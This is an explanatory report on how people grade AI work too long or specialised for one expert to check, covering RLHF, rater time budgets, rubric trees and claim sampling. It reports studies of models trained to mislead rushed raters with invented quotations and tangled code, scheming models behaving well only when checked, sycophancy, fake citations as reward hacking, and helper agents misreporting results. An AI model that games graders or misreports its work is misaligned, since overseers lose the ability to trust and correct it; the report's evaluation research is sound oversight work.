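# Evaluating model work that exceeds what any single human expert can check

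## What one expert can and cannot check

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write mathematical proofs, computer programs, medical answers and research reports. People have to judge this work because developers use the judgments to train their models, and anyone who relies on the work needs to know how good it is. When judging requires expertise, developers hire *expert raters*, people with professional or research-level knowledge of a field who grade model work in it. Models have begun to produce work that no single expert can check in full, and a grade from someone who could not check the work is much less reliable than it appears.

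### The rater's job

A rating task consists of a piece of model work, a question about it, and the time the rater has to answer. Often the rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Sometimes the rater fills in a *rubric*, a list of criteria scored separately (for a legal brief, two points for citing the controlling statute and one for the correct filing deadline). The rater may also be asked to write a *critique*, a claim that a specific part of the work is wrong, with the reason.

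Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of turning such grades into training. The developer collects many choices between pairs of answers, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score $r$, and the usual formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

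$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The rater is expected to pick A half the time if A and B have the same score, and about 88 percent of the time if A's score is higher by 2. The developer then trains the language model, over many rounds, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Rubrics can also be used in training, with the share of points earned as the score.

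In RLHF, the reward model can learn what is true only from the raters. If they regularly miss a certain kind of error, the model doesn't learn to penalize it, and if the flawed answer reads better than the honest one, the model learns to reward the flaw. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) say in *Human-AI Complementarity* that this is why RLHF gets harder as models improve, since unreliable feedback can reward output that is only superficially good, such as misleading claims and flattery.

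Developers used to get much of their feedback from crowd workers, who take short online jobs without special training, but models are now too capable for many of them to check. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 475 people through the data-work platform Prolific, screened them for general competence, and asked them whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The raters matched the answer key 75.1 percent of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine matched it 87.7 percent of the time. The answer key itself came from higher-quality human raters, so the gap reflects whom one hires more than any limit on human judgment. Specialists can also set standards that crowd workers can't. Tests can check a program, but no such test exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to describe in detail what a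 good one looks like, according to reporting excerpted by beSpacific.

Mercor, a San Francisco firm that supplies such experts, said it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’*), and its website claimed an average rate of $86 an hour. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for experts in condensed matter physics, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. High pay does not guarantee that labs get human expertise. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said that some contractors had used AI to critique the AI, which is partly why the firm makes its workers install time-tracking software.

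### Four ways to exceed one expert

Even a rater who is honest, well paid and as good as anyone in the field can miss flaws in a model's work, and the remedy depends on why they miss them.

**The work is too long to read.** A reviewer who carefully reads 300 lines an hour (an assumed rate; people and programs vary a lot) would need 1,000 hours, about half a working year, to read a 300,000-line program once. The reviewer could understand any given page, but there are too many of them. The remedy is to test what the program does automatically and have the reviewer read a sample, or the parts where a fault would do the most harm.

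**The work spans more fields than one person knows.** *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can say with confidence that an illness is not cardiovascular but cannot say what it is. Extra time won't help unless the cardiologist trains in a second specialty. The work needs a *panel*, two or more experts whose separate judgments somebody combines into one verdict. Somebody also has to check the reasoning that connects the fields, since an answer can satisfy the cardiologist and the oncologist separately and still go wrong there.

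**Checking some outputs requires new work.** An expert can follow every sentence of a model's report on experiments that would have taken a person six weeks and still not know whether the numbers are right. Finding out would require running the experiments again. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a written proof skips a supposedly easy step. The reader has to supply the step, which may take a month or turn out to be false. It helps to divide the output into separate claims, find the few on which the conclusion depends, and redo the work behind those.

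**The model's reasoning may be too hard to follow**, even for an expert with the right training and enough time. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the physicists who vetted a 1,147-page AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it. In mathematics, an argument can be written as a *formal proof* in a language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every logical step. Arguments about monetary policy can't be checked this way, so when one is too hard to follow, the best an expert can do is ask for a simpler one or reject it.

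Real tasks combine these obstacles. An evaluator can quickly find the main one by asking whether the expert, given another month, would most want quiet reading time, a colleague from another department, a laboratory, or a better explanation.

### Counting the mistakes

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. *False acceptance* is passing work that is in fact wrong; *false rejection* is rejecting work that is in fact right. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed work that the review finds. With invented numbers, for an expert who reviews 200 model answers of which 40 are wrong:

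| | Expert passes it | Expert rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Answer is right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The expert catches 28 of the 40 wrong answers, a detection rate of 70 percent, and falsely accepts the other 12, or 30 percent. The expert also falsely rejects 16 of the 160 right answers, or 10 percent. Of the 156 answers that pass, 12 are wrong, or nearly 8 percent.

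If the model improves until only 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the same expert with the same habits catches 7 of the 10 and rejects 19 of the 190 right answers. So of 26 rejections, 19 are mistakes. The expert is right in 178 cases out of 200, or 89 percent, while a colleague who passes every answer without reading it scores 95 percent. That colleague is practising *deference*, which means accepting the model's answer because it is usually right, without checking it. When errors are rare, a reviewer who checks nothing can therefore score higher than one who checks on overall accuracy, the figure that most studies lead with. The detection rate does not have this defect, since the colleague's is zero, so it matters to ask for it separately.

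An expert's detection rate also depends on whether it counts flawed proofs or individual errors. An expert who finds one of five errors in a proof has caught the flawed proof but only 20 percent of the errors. Finding one error may be enough to decide whether to publish, but it isn't enough to tell the model's developer what to fix.

### One piece of work, or the system that made it

Evidence about whether one piece of a system's work is right can be nearly useless for judging whether the system's work can be trusted in general, and vice versa.

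Suppose an expert draws 100 pieces of a system's work at random, checks them completely and finds no errors. We can then say with 95 percent confidence that the system's true error rate is below 3 percent. If the expert catches only 70 percent of errors, that limit rises to a little over 4 percent. Either result is useful for judging the system as a whole, but the next piece of work could still be wrong. Similarly, the method of Yin and colleagues combines many specialists' verdicts of the form "not my field's disease" to estimate how often a system is right, but leaves most of the individual answers unconfirmed.

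The inference also fails in the other direction, because a sound formal proof in one paper doesn't show that the other papers released with it are correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.

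A worse problem with sampling is that the pieces an expert can check completely are the short, single-field, easy-to-follow ones, about which nobody needs much reassurance. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates output-focused evaluation, which judges the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which studies the system that produced it. Where experts can't judge the output, researchers have to rely on process-focused evaluation. They observe how a system behaves on tasks they can check well and try to establish that it will behave the same way on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks this behavioural study could be extremely powerful, even without much ability to look inside the model, provided the model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly pursues its own goal and might well do honest work only where it expects somebody to check, so a clean record on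 checkable tasks is weak evidence about how it behaves on the rest.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Experts may be able to check work well beyond what they could produce, not just slightly beyond it as assumed so far. A referee who could not have found a proof in ten years can sometimes confirm it in a week, and many people who cannot cook can tell when soup is burnt. If checking is generally much easier than producing, the limit on what one expert can check is far above what that expert can produce, and models have a long way to go before they pass it.

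In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who researches alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), claims that checking academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. He does not claim that checking is easier for every task, and some exceptions came up in the discussion at the talk. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than determining whether a scribble is your signature.

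The clearest support for the idea that checking is easier than producing comes from computer science. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. The pair is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly and that leaves no doubt. Problems whose solutions come with such certificates make up the class that computer scientists call NP, and for many of them nobody knows a fast way to find a solution. But *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short essay, points out that NP is by definition the class of problems for which checking is easy, so it shows only that checking is easier than producing where checking is easy. The essay's counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program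 whether it will stop.

The counterexample is correct, but it proves less than it might seem to. An expert rater has to judge only the program under review, not every possible program, and can require its author to write it in a style that makes it obvious that it halts. The reviewer's job is much easier if they may reject anything unclear instead of having to rule correctly on everything. But they will then reject some correct work, and the loss could be large if the best work is also the least clear.

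In most practical cases, whether an expert can check a claim seems to depend on whether it has a short certificate, meaning evidence that settles the claim and is easy to check. A claim may have one even if its denial does not. For example, an expert can confirm that a program has a security hole by running the attack and watching it succeed. There is usually no short certificate that a program has no security hole, because the expert would have to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of. An expert can therefore often confirm a correct critique of work that the same expert could never have certified as sound. Tests that the expert writes in advance help only for the properties the expert managed to specify, and specifying everything one wants from a large program can take as long as writing it.

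A certificate most extends what one person can check when it is a formal proof. On November 20th 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, announced that he had found, with its model Claude, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At the 300 lines an hour assumed above, one person would need 28 working years to read it. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the language's checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. No person needs to read all the code, because a small program called the kernel checks it. People still have to do the *statement check*, which means confirming that the code proves what its author claimed. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026),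 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, call that the hard question for a problem like theirs.

No kernel can accept or reject the conclusion of a six-week study, or of most other research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues oppose Leike's claim most directly, arguing that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If they are right, research done by AI will contain errors that reviewers miss even when no model is trying to deceive anyone. Because reviewers would tend to err in the same direction, adding more of the same kind would not help much. Leike can answer that researchers already catch one another's mistakes in fields without formal criteria, but this usually takes years and failed replications, which is too slow for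 grading a training run. Neither position rests on a measurement of how often experts miss errors in AI research of this kind. Measuring that requires work whose flaws somebody already knows, as in *sandwiching* experiments, where people who know less than a model judge its work and are then checked against better-informed experts or known answers.

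## How much time to give each rating task

An expert who misses an error in half an hour might have found it in three hours. The *time budget* is the expert time allotted to one rating task, and whoever organizes the grading has to set it before anyone knows how well hidden the errors are. With a large budget, the experts can grade only a few pieces of work. If the budget is too small, the grades look just like careful ones, and training on them can favor mistakes that take longer to find than the raters have.

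### What grading takes in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, reports how long the tasks take to do and to grade. On 220 of the tasks, experts compared unlabeled deliverables from models and human professionals. By their own estimates, professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task. Experts grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes, a little over a quarter as long.

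Even with those hours, two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed only 71 percent of the time, on a measure that counts a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two people picking winners by coin toss would score 50 percent. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably about taste, since the experts also judged style and layout, so we can't tell from the 71 percent whether another hour would have helped.

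For someone who simply wants to use the work, the same data put a limit on how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a professional asks the model once, reviews the result for $R$ minutes, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If $H$ is the time the task takes by hand and $w$ is the share of model work that is good enough, the expected total is $R + (1-w)H$, ignoring the model's own running time. This beats doing the task by hand only if

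$$R < wH$$

GPT-4o's work beat the human professional's 12.5 percent of the time, so review saves time only if it takes less than about 50 minutes. The graders needed 109 minutes, so asking GPT-4o and checking its answer was slower than doing the task without it. GPT-5 won 39 percent of the time, which raises the limit to 158 minutes, so using it and reviewing its work saved time. The limit doesn't apply to grading for training or measurement, because there the developer needs the grade itself.

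Proofs from university courses take less time to grade. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours, or about 44 minutes per proof if every model answered every problem (1,360 proofs). Two experts graded each problem where possible, so a single grading may have taken closer to 22 minutes. In that time, the grader picked one of six scores between 0 and 1, justified it and marked the errors.

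### A worked example: 1,147 pages

Research mathematics is slower again. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a two-day meeting at which 30 referees graded 39 AI solutions to unpublished research problems. The solutions ran to at most 12 pages and each got at least two reports, so 60 referee-days produced at least 78 reports:

$$\frac{60}{78} \approx 0.77 \text{ day per report}, \qquad \frac{0.77}{12} \times 1{,}147 \approx 74 \text{ days}$$

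At that pace, one referee would need about 74 working days, or 15 weeks, to read the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof once. A second independent report would take another 15 weeks.

This scaling is rough because some solutions got a third report, which would lower the figure, and many were presumably shorter than 12 pages, which would raise it. If the solutions averaged 8 pages, the same calculation gives 110 days.

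The larger problem is that the calculation assumes page 900 is no harder to check than page 9. A step on page 900 may rely on a lemma from page 40, and the lemma may hold only under a condition that the author dropped on page 600. To catch the error, the referee has to remember the condition or look it up again. A 12-page proof has 66 pairs of pages that could conflict, and a 1,147-page proof has about 657,000. Most of those pairs are unrelated, so the work grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but still faster than the page count. Seventy-four days is therefore probably too low, unless much of the proof is routine calculation that a referee can safely skim.

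### What extra time buys

Patent offices offer evidence about how people review work with less time, because a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites research that found that after such promotions examiners search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less often valid. Promoted examiners differ from new ones in other ways too, but their extra experience ought to make them better. The direction of the effect matters for grading. An examiner has to find a problem to reject an application but not to approve one, so a shortage of time mostly causes false acceptance.

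The organization running the review may not notice when reviewers start missing more flawed work. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are only the ones that reviewers catch. In an invented example, reviewers have 1,000 hours a month for 500 pieces of work, 100 of them flawed. They spend two hours on each piece, catch 70 of the flawed ones and miss 30. Then the model's output doubles to 1,000 pieces, 200 of them flawed. The reviewers now have one hour for each piece, and their detection rate drops to 45 percent, so they catch 90 flawed pieces and miss 110. Their manager sees that they caught more than before, but not that the number they missed has nearly quadrupled.

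*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment that directly varied checking effort, though the reviewer was an AI model. The model checked drafts of a financial brief that gave three figures for each of three companies, and it could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. At each limit, it reviewed 25 defective drafts. It caught none of them with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine.

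The paper predicted diminishing returns, and the first lookup did add far more than any later one. But after that, each extra lookup added about 8 or 9 points right up to the end. A reviewer of a brief with nine figures is done after checking all nine, but a research report has no fixed list of things to check. The expert finds the easy errors first, takes longer to find the next ones, and eventually rereads pages that already look fine.

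Fatigue may further reduce the benefit of extra time, though there is little evidence on this. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a small study, judges picked the more human-looking of two texts and did about as well late in a session as early on. The fastest quarter of their answers, all given in under 10.6 seconds, had accuracy close to chance. Judgments made in seconds are weak evidence of how well someone checks a proof in the sixth hour, so an organizer who plans six-hour sessions should record when in the session raters find each error.

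### One long reading or several short ones

Four expert-hours could go to one reader or be split among four. If readers miss different things, several short readings have an advantage because each reader can catch errors the others overlooked. But every reader has to learn the task, open the files and work out the notation before finding anything, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that review does get faster as a professional becomes more comfortable with the task.

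A simple model shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a reader needs $s$ hours to get oriented and afterwards finds a given error within $t$ hours of starting with probability

$$d(t) = 0.7\left(1 - e^{-(t-s)/2}\right)$$

No amount of time takes this reader past 70 percent. If readers miss errors independently, four expert-hours give these detection rates:

| How the four hours are spent | No orientation needed | One hour of orientation each |
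|---|---|---|
| One reader for 4 hours | 61% | 54% |
| Two readers for 2 hours each | 69% | 47% |
| Four readers for 1 hour each | 72% | 0% |

When orientation is cheap, four readers win. With an hour of orientation, they never get started.

Readers do seem to notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied reviews of papers in Nature-family journals and found that a second human reviewer raised only 25.8 percent of the points the first had raised. This supports a second reading for work that a new reader can understand quickly, such as a short proof or a single function. It doesn't show that the second reviewer was catching errors, since reviewers also differ in what they care about. Readers who share a blind spot will also miss the same errors. For long work with many internal references, one person probably has to read the whole thing, in several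 sittings if fatigue is a problem.

### When a model trains on rushed grades

The discussion so far has assumed that the model makes the same errors however much time raters have. During training, the errors change because the model changes in response to the grades. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people who have only a few minutes per answer.

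In the question-answering task, raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. They could consult the passage, and they saw a model's argument for one of the answers. The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. Several people working without a time limit had set the answer key for the reading questions, and the key for the programming problems came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

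The raters judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The training used substitutes for the raters' hurried verdicts. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For the programming tasks, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because they had noticed that raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average.

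| Task and reward | Change in approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, raters approved more of its answers, although the answers were hardly any more likely to be right. False acceptance rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Laziness doesn't explain the rise, because raters used the full three minutes on the questions and, of the 600 seconds allowed for programs, spent 540 before training and 558 after.

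The raters' written reasons help explain the change. Before training, the model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and supported by invented quotations. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so raters stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. One such program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a classifier applied to a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

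### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect came from bugs. In the question-answering task, the training code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn little except how to sound convincing. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

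They then reran one of the three setups, the questions with the general reward model. With a newer model, whole passages and some smaller changes, correctness rose from 49 to 72 percent during training instead of stagnating. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, correctness stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done in the original setup. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or rerun the other two setups.

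According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real human evaluation has the same limits. That defense is only partly convincing. Someone with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, while the reward model couldn't check anything, and the paper had presented its setup as ordinary training. The measurements on people are still useful, since raters with the same few minutes did accept more wrong answers after training. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF has this effect by default. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the time limit, so nobody knows how much six or sixty minutes would have reduced the effect.

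Later work applies the idea to other failures. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how preference data can bias a reward toward flattery. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of open models, calls the experiment by Wen and colleagues the closest earlier result. It observes that someone has to check an answer to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, an expensive step that developers skip when they collect preferences.

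### Why training finds the limit of the budget

Both the original result and the failed replication fit a simple account of what a grade rewards. Let $q$ be the share of a model's answers that are right and $d$ the share of wrong answers that raters catch within the budget. Ignoring false rejections, the share that passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = q + (1-q)(1-d)$$

If half the answers are right and raters catch 60 percent of the wrong ones, 70 percent of all answers pass. Training could raise this to 76 percent by making 60 percent of the answers right. The pass rate could also reach 76 percent with half the answers still wrong, if raters caught only 48 percent of them. Both changes raise the pass rate equally, so training on these grades does not favor the one that makes more answers right.

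If raters catch a wrong answer with probability $d$, it passes with probability $1-d$, so making it right raises its chance of passing by only $d$. That gain is 60 percentage points when raters catch 60 percent of errors, and 10 points when they catch 10 percent. If the model can't do a task at all, it can raise its pass rate only by making errors harder to find. The shortened passages put the model in roughly this position. Once it could read the whole passage, getting the answer right became the easier way to score.

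If this account is correct, short time budgets do the most damage on the hardest tasks, where raters miss many errors and correct answers are rare. The model loses reward for errors that a rater can find within the budget, so those errors become rarer, while errors that take longer to find remain.

### Setting the budget

An organizer should run a pilot with perhaps 40 pieces of work with known flaws and as many sound ones, mixed so that raters don't know in advance which kind they have. Models' own errors are better than planted ones, which may be easier to spot, but planting is quicker. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, planted errors in the system's output. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct output, but they revised only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was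 right. A pilot should measure raters' final grades as well as their comments, because an objection that doesn't change the grade won't affect training.

**Detection over time.** Raters get more time than anyone expects to need, say four hours, and record a provisional grade after 15 minutes, 30 minutes and every hour. The organizer can then plot detection against time from a single reading of each piece. Suppose raters have caught 21 of the 40 flawed pieces after one hour, 27 after two and 29 after four. They caught six more in the second hour, but only two more in the last two hours. The organizer should also plot false rejections, since raters with time to spare may start objecting to things that are fine.

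**The organizer should set the time limit where the detection curve flattens**, which here is at two hours. The detection rate at two hours is 68 percent, but with only 40 flawed pieces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent. Raters who expect four hours also pace themselves differently, so a few fresh raters should try the two-hour limit before it becomes the rule. If the job requires 90 percent detection, no time limit on this curve is enough, and the organizer has to divide the work, add experts or have a machine check part of it.

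During training, the curve also goes out of date. The organizer should repeat the pilot with errors from the newly trained model, and in the meantime give a few randomly chosen pieces a much longer reading. If 200 tasks a month get two hours each, spending ten hours on each of 10 others raises the total from 400 hours to 500. Training may be favoring the flaws that turn up only in the long readings.

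**Allow "could not determine" as a grade.** A rater who runs out of time with the main step unchecked should be able to record that, instead of guessing. The option also has to pay. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for "unsure", because they wanted to discourage that answer. A rater with no idea could expect $5 from a confident guess. In general, if a right verdict pays $a$, a wrong one $b$ and an undetermined one $u$, a rater who cares only about money should guess whenever the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

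$$p > \frac{u-b}{a-b}$$

If "could not determine" pays $2, a rater earns more on average by guessing whenever their chance of being right is above 12.5 percent. To make raters abstain unless they are at least 80 percent sure, it would have to pay $7.40, but then a rater could earn $7.40 without opening the file. To discourage this, the organizer can require a note of what the rater checked and what would settle the rest, and slip in some pieces whose flaws the pilot raters found quickly.

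The organizer must also decide how to treat an undetermined grade in training. Counting it as a pass rewards work that nobody can check. Counting it as a failure pushes the model toward work that experts can follow, but also penalizes some correct answers. Leaving such work out of the training data avoids both problems, but does nothing to discourage obscure work. When the goal is measurement, the evaluation should report the undetermined share beside the score. If experts pass 60 percent of a model's work, reject 25 percent and can't settle 15 percent, the correct share could be anywhere from 60 to 75 percent, even if all their verdicts are right.

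## Dividing a long research output into parts that can be graded

A report that represents six weeks of work may contain several hundred claims, too many for one expert to check within any practical time limit. The organizer can split the report into smaller rating tasks and combine the grades. Experts can grade the report against a detailed rubric or check a random sample of its claims. Both methods can give a high score to a report that fails as a whole.

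### A tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents (models that run programs and use tools on their own) can replicate the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The researchers wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper.

Each rubric is a tree. For a paper on reinforcement learning, the root requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper. One requirement below it is that the methods are in place. That branch narrows to the model's architecture, then to one component of it, and finally to a yes-or-no question about whether the code rescales a number and sorts it into 32 bins. Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could answer each question in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such questions,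 called leaves, or about 416 per paper. At 15 minutes each, one replication would take 104 hours to grade, though in practice experts needed tens of hours.

A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Starace and colleagues set the weights $w_i$ by hand, according to how much each item matters compared with its neighbors, regardless of how hard it is to do. Some leaves cover whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's.

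Averaging gives partial credit, which is useful for tracking progress. But if a rubric gives weight 2 to the code, 1 to running it and 1 to matching the results, a replication with plausible code that runs but reproduces none of the results scores 75 percent. That score can help compare two agents, but it doesn't show whether the paper's finding holds up. The benchmark itself showed a large gap between code that looks right and a working replication. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4 percent when only the code counted and 24.4 percent on the full rubric.

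Because grading by hand was slow, Starace and colleagues built an AI judge that grades each leaf separately. They tested it on human-graded partial replications of five papers. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge matched the human grades on 83 percent of leaves, compared with 48 percent for random guessing. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong passes and wrong fails, was also 0.83. The judge cost about $66 per paper, compared with their estimate of $1,200 for an expert's 12 hours.

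One might hope that a judge's mistakes on individual leaves cancel out over 400 of them. Random noise does, but a bias remains. If the judge is wrong on 17 percent of leaves whether the right answer is pass or fail, and all leaves have equal weight, a replication that truly satisfies a share $p$ of them gets an expected score of

$$0.83p + 0.17(1-p)$$

A replication that deserves 20 percent gets about 30, and one that deserves 80 gets about 70. The ranking stays the same, but the scores are too close together. An organizer can correct for this by having experts grade a few hundred leaves and measuring how often the judge errs in each direction.

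The bigger obstacle to using such trees is that somebody has to know what the finished work should look like. PaperBench used published papers whose authors were willing to help. For research on an open question, nobody can write a leaf that specifies the expected result.

### A sample of claims

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports, each with around 25 claims. Research groups that worked with it estimated that they would have needed about six months to produce the findings of a long run.

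Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of their system, Kosmos, by drawing 102 statements at random from three of its reports. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, the scientific literature, or an interpretation that combined findings. Expert scientists then marked each one as supported or refuted. They checked claims about data by writing their own analysis, and claims about the literature by searching for papers themselves. They could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on, so they could not simply follow its reasoning and agree. One expert who repeated an analysis found that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. With the right values, a correlation that Kosmos had called very strong was not significant.

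The published percentages imply the counts below. The last column is a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from them.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The overall figure in the paper's abstract depends on the mix of statement types. Interpretations did worst and made up less than a fifth of the sample, yet they are what a reader takes away from a report. An organizer who cares about them should sample each type separately. Checking 34 statements of each type would have narrowed the margin of error on interpretations from about 22 points to 17, with the same total of 102 checks.

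Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because Mitchener and colleagues chose the three reports as representative, and statements from one report share a dataset and often a mistake. We would learn more about Kosmos from ten statements in each of ten reports than from 34 in each of three. Checking a sample of statements also can't reveal what a report left out. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most worth running.

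### What sampling can find

If experts check $n$ randomly chosen claims and a share $p$ is right, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If graders check a random sample of 100 claims and find that 80 are right, the margin of error is 7.8 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 percent. Halving the margin takes a sample of 400. The length of the report hardly affects the margin when the report contains many more claims than the sample. Sampling therefore works for reports that are too long to read if their entries are useful independently of each other, as in a database of chemical properties or a survey of 2,000 papers. If 5 percent of the entries are wrong, the rest are still useful.

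If an argument has 400 steps and one fatal error, an expert who checks 60 random steps has a 15 percent chance of checking the bad one. If the expert would recognize the error 70 percent of the time when checking that step, the chance of catching it is 10.5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of checking the bad step, the expert must check 360 of the 400 steps.

The estimate of accuracy is misleading here too. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all 400 are right is

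$$0.99^{400} \approx 0.018$$

A 400-step argument can be almost certainly wrong even if each step is 99 percent likely to be correct. For the whole argument to have a 90 percent chance of being correct, the error rate per step must be below about 1 in 3,800. Showing that with random checks would take more than 11,000 checks without an error, but there are only 400 steps to check.

Most research falls between the database and the chain. The conclusion depends on a few claims, while many others only add detail, so an expert should mark the claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were false before drawing any sample. If 40 of the 400 claims are marked, the 60 checks cover them all with 20 left over. This works only if the expert marks the right claims, and a fluent model can make a decisive assumption look like a routine remark.

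### Good parts, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people who already knew the research question thoroughly grade whole research projects. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave it to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have drifted from what is expected.

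Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for computing, and open access to the web. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one a 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents did much of what a rubric would list. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to improve their conclusions. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

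The reviewers objected to how the pieces fitted together. In the persona paper, the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied, and one reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Each failed test may well have been reported accurately, but a handful of failures can't support that conclusion. Checking each test separately would have missed this error, because it was in the inference from the tests to the conclusion.

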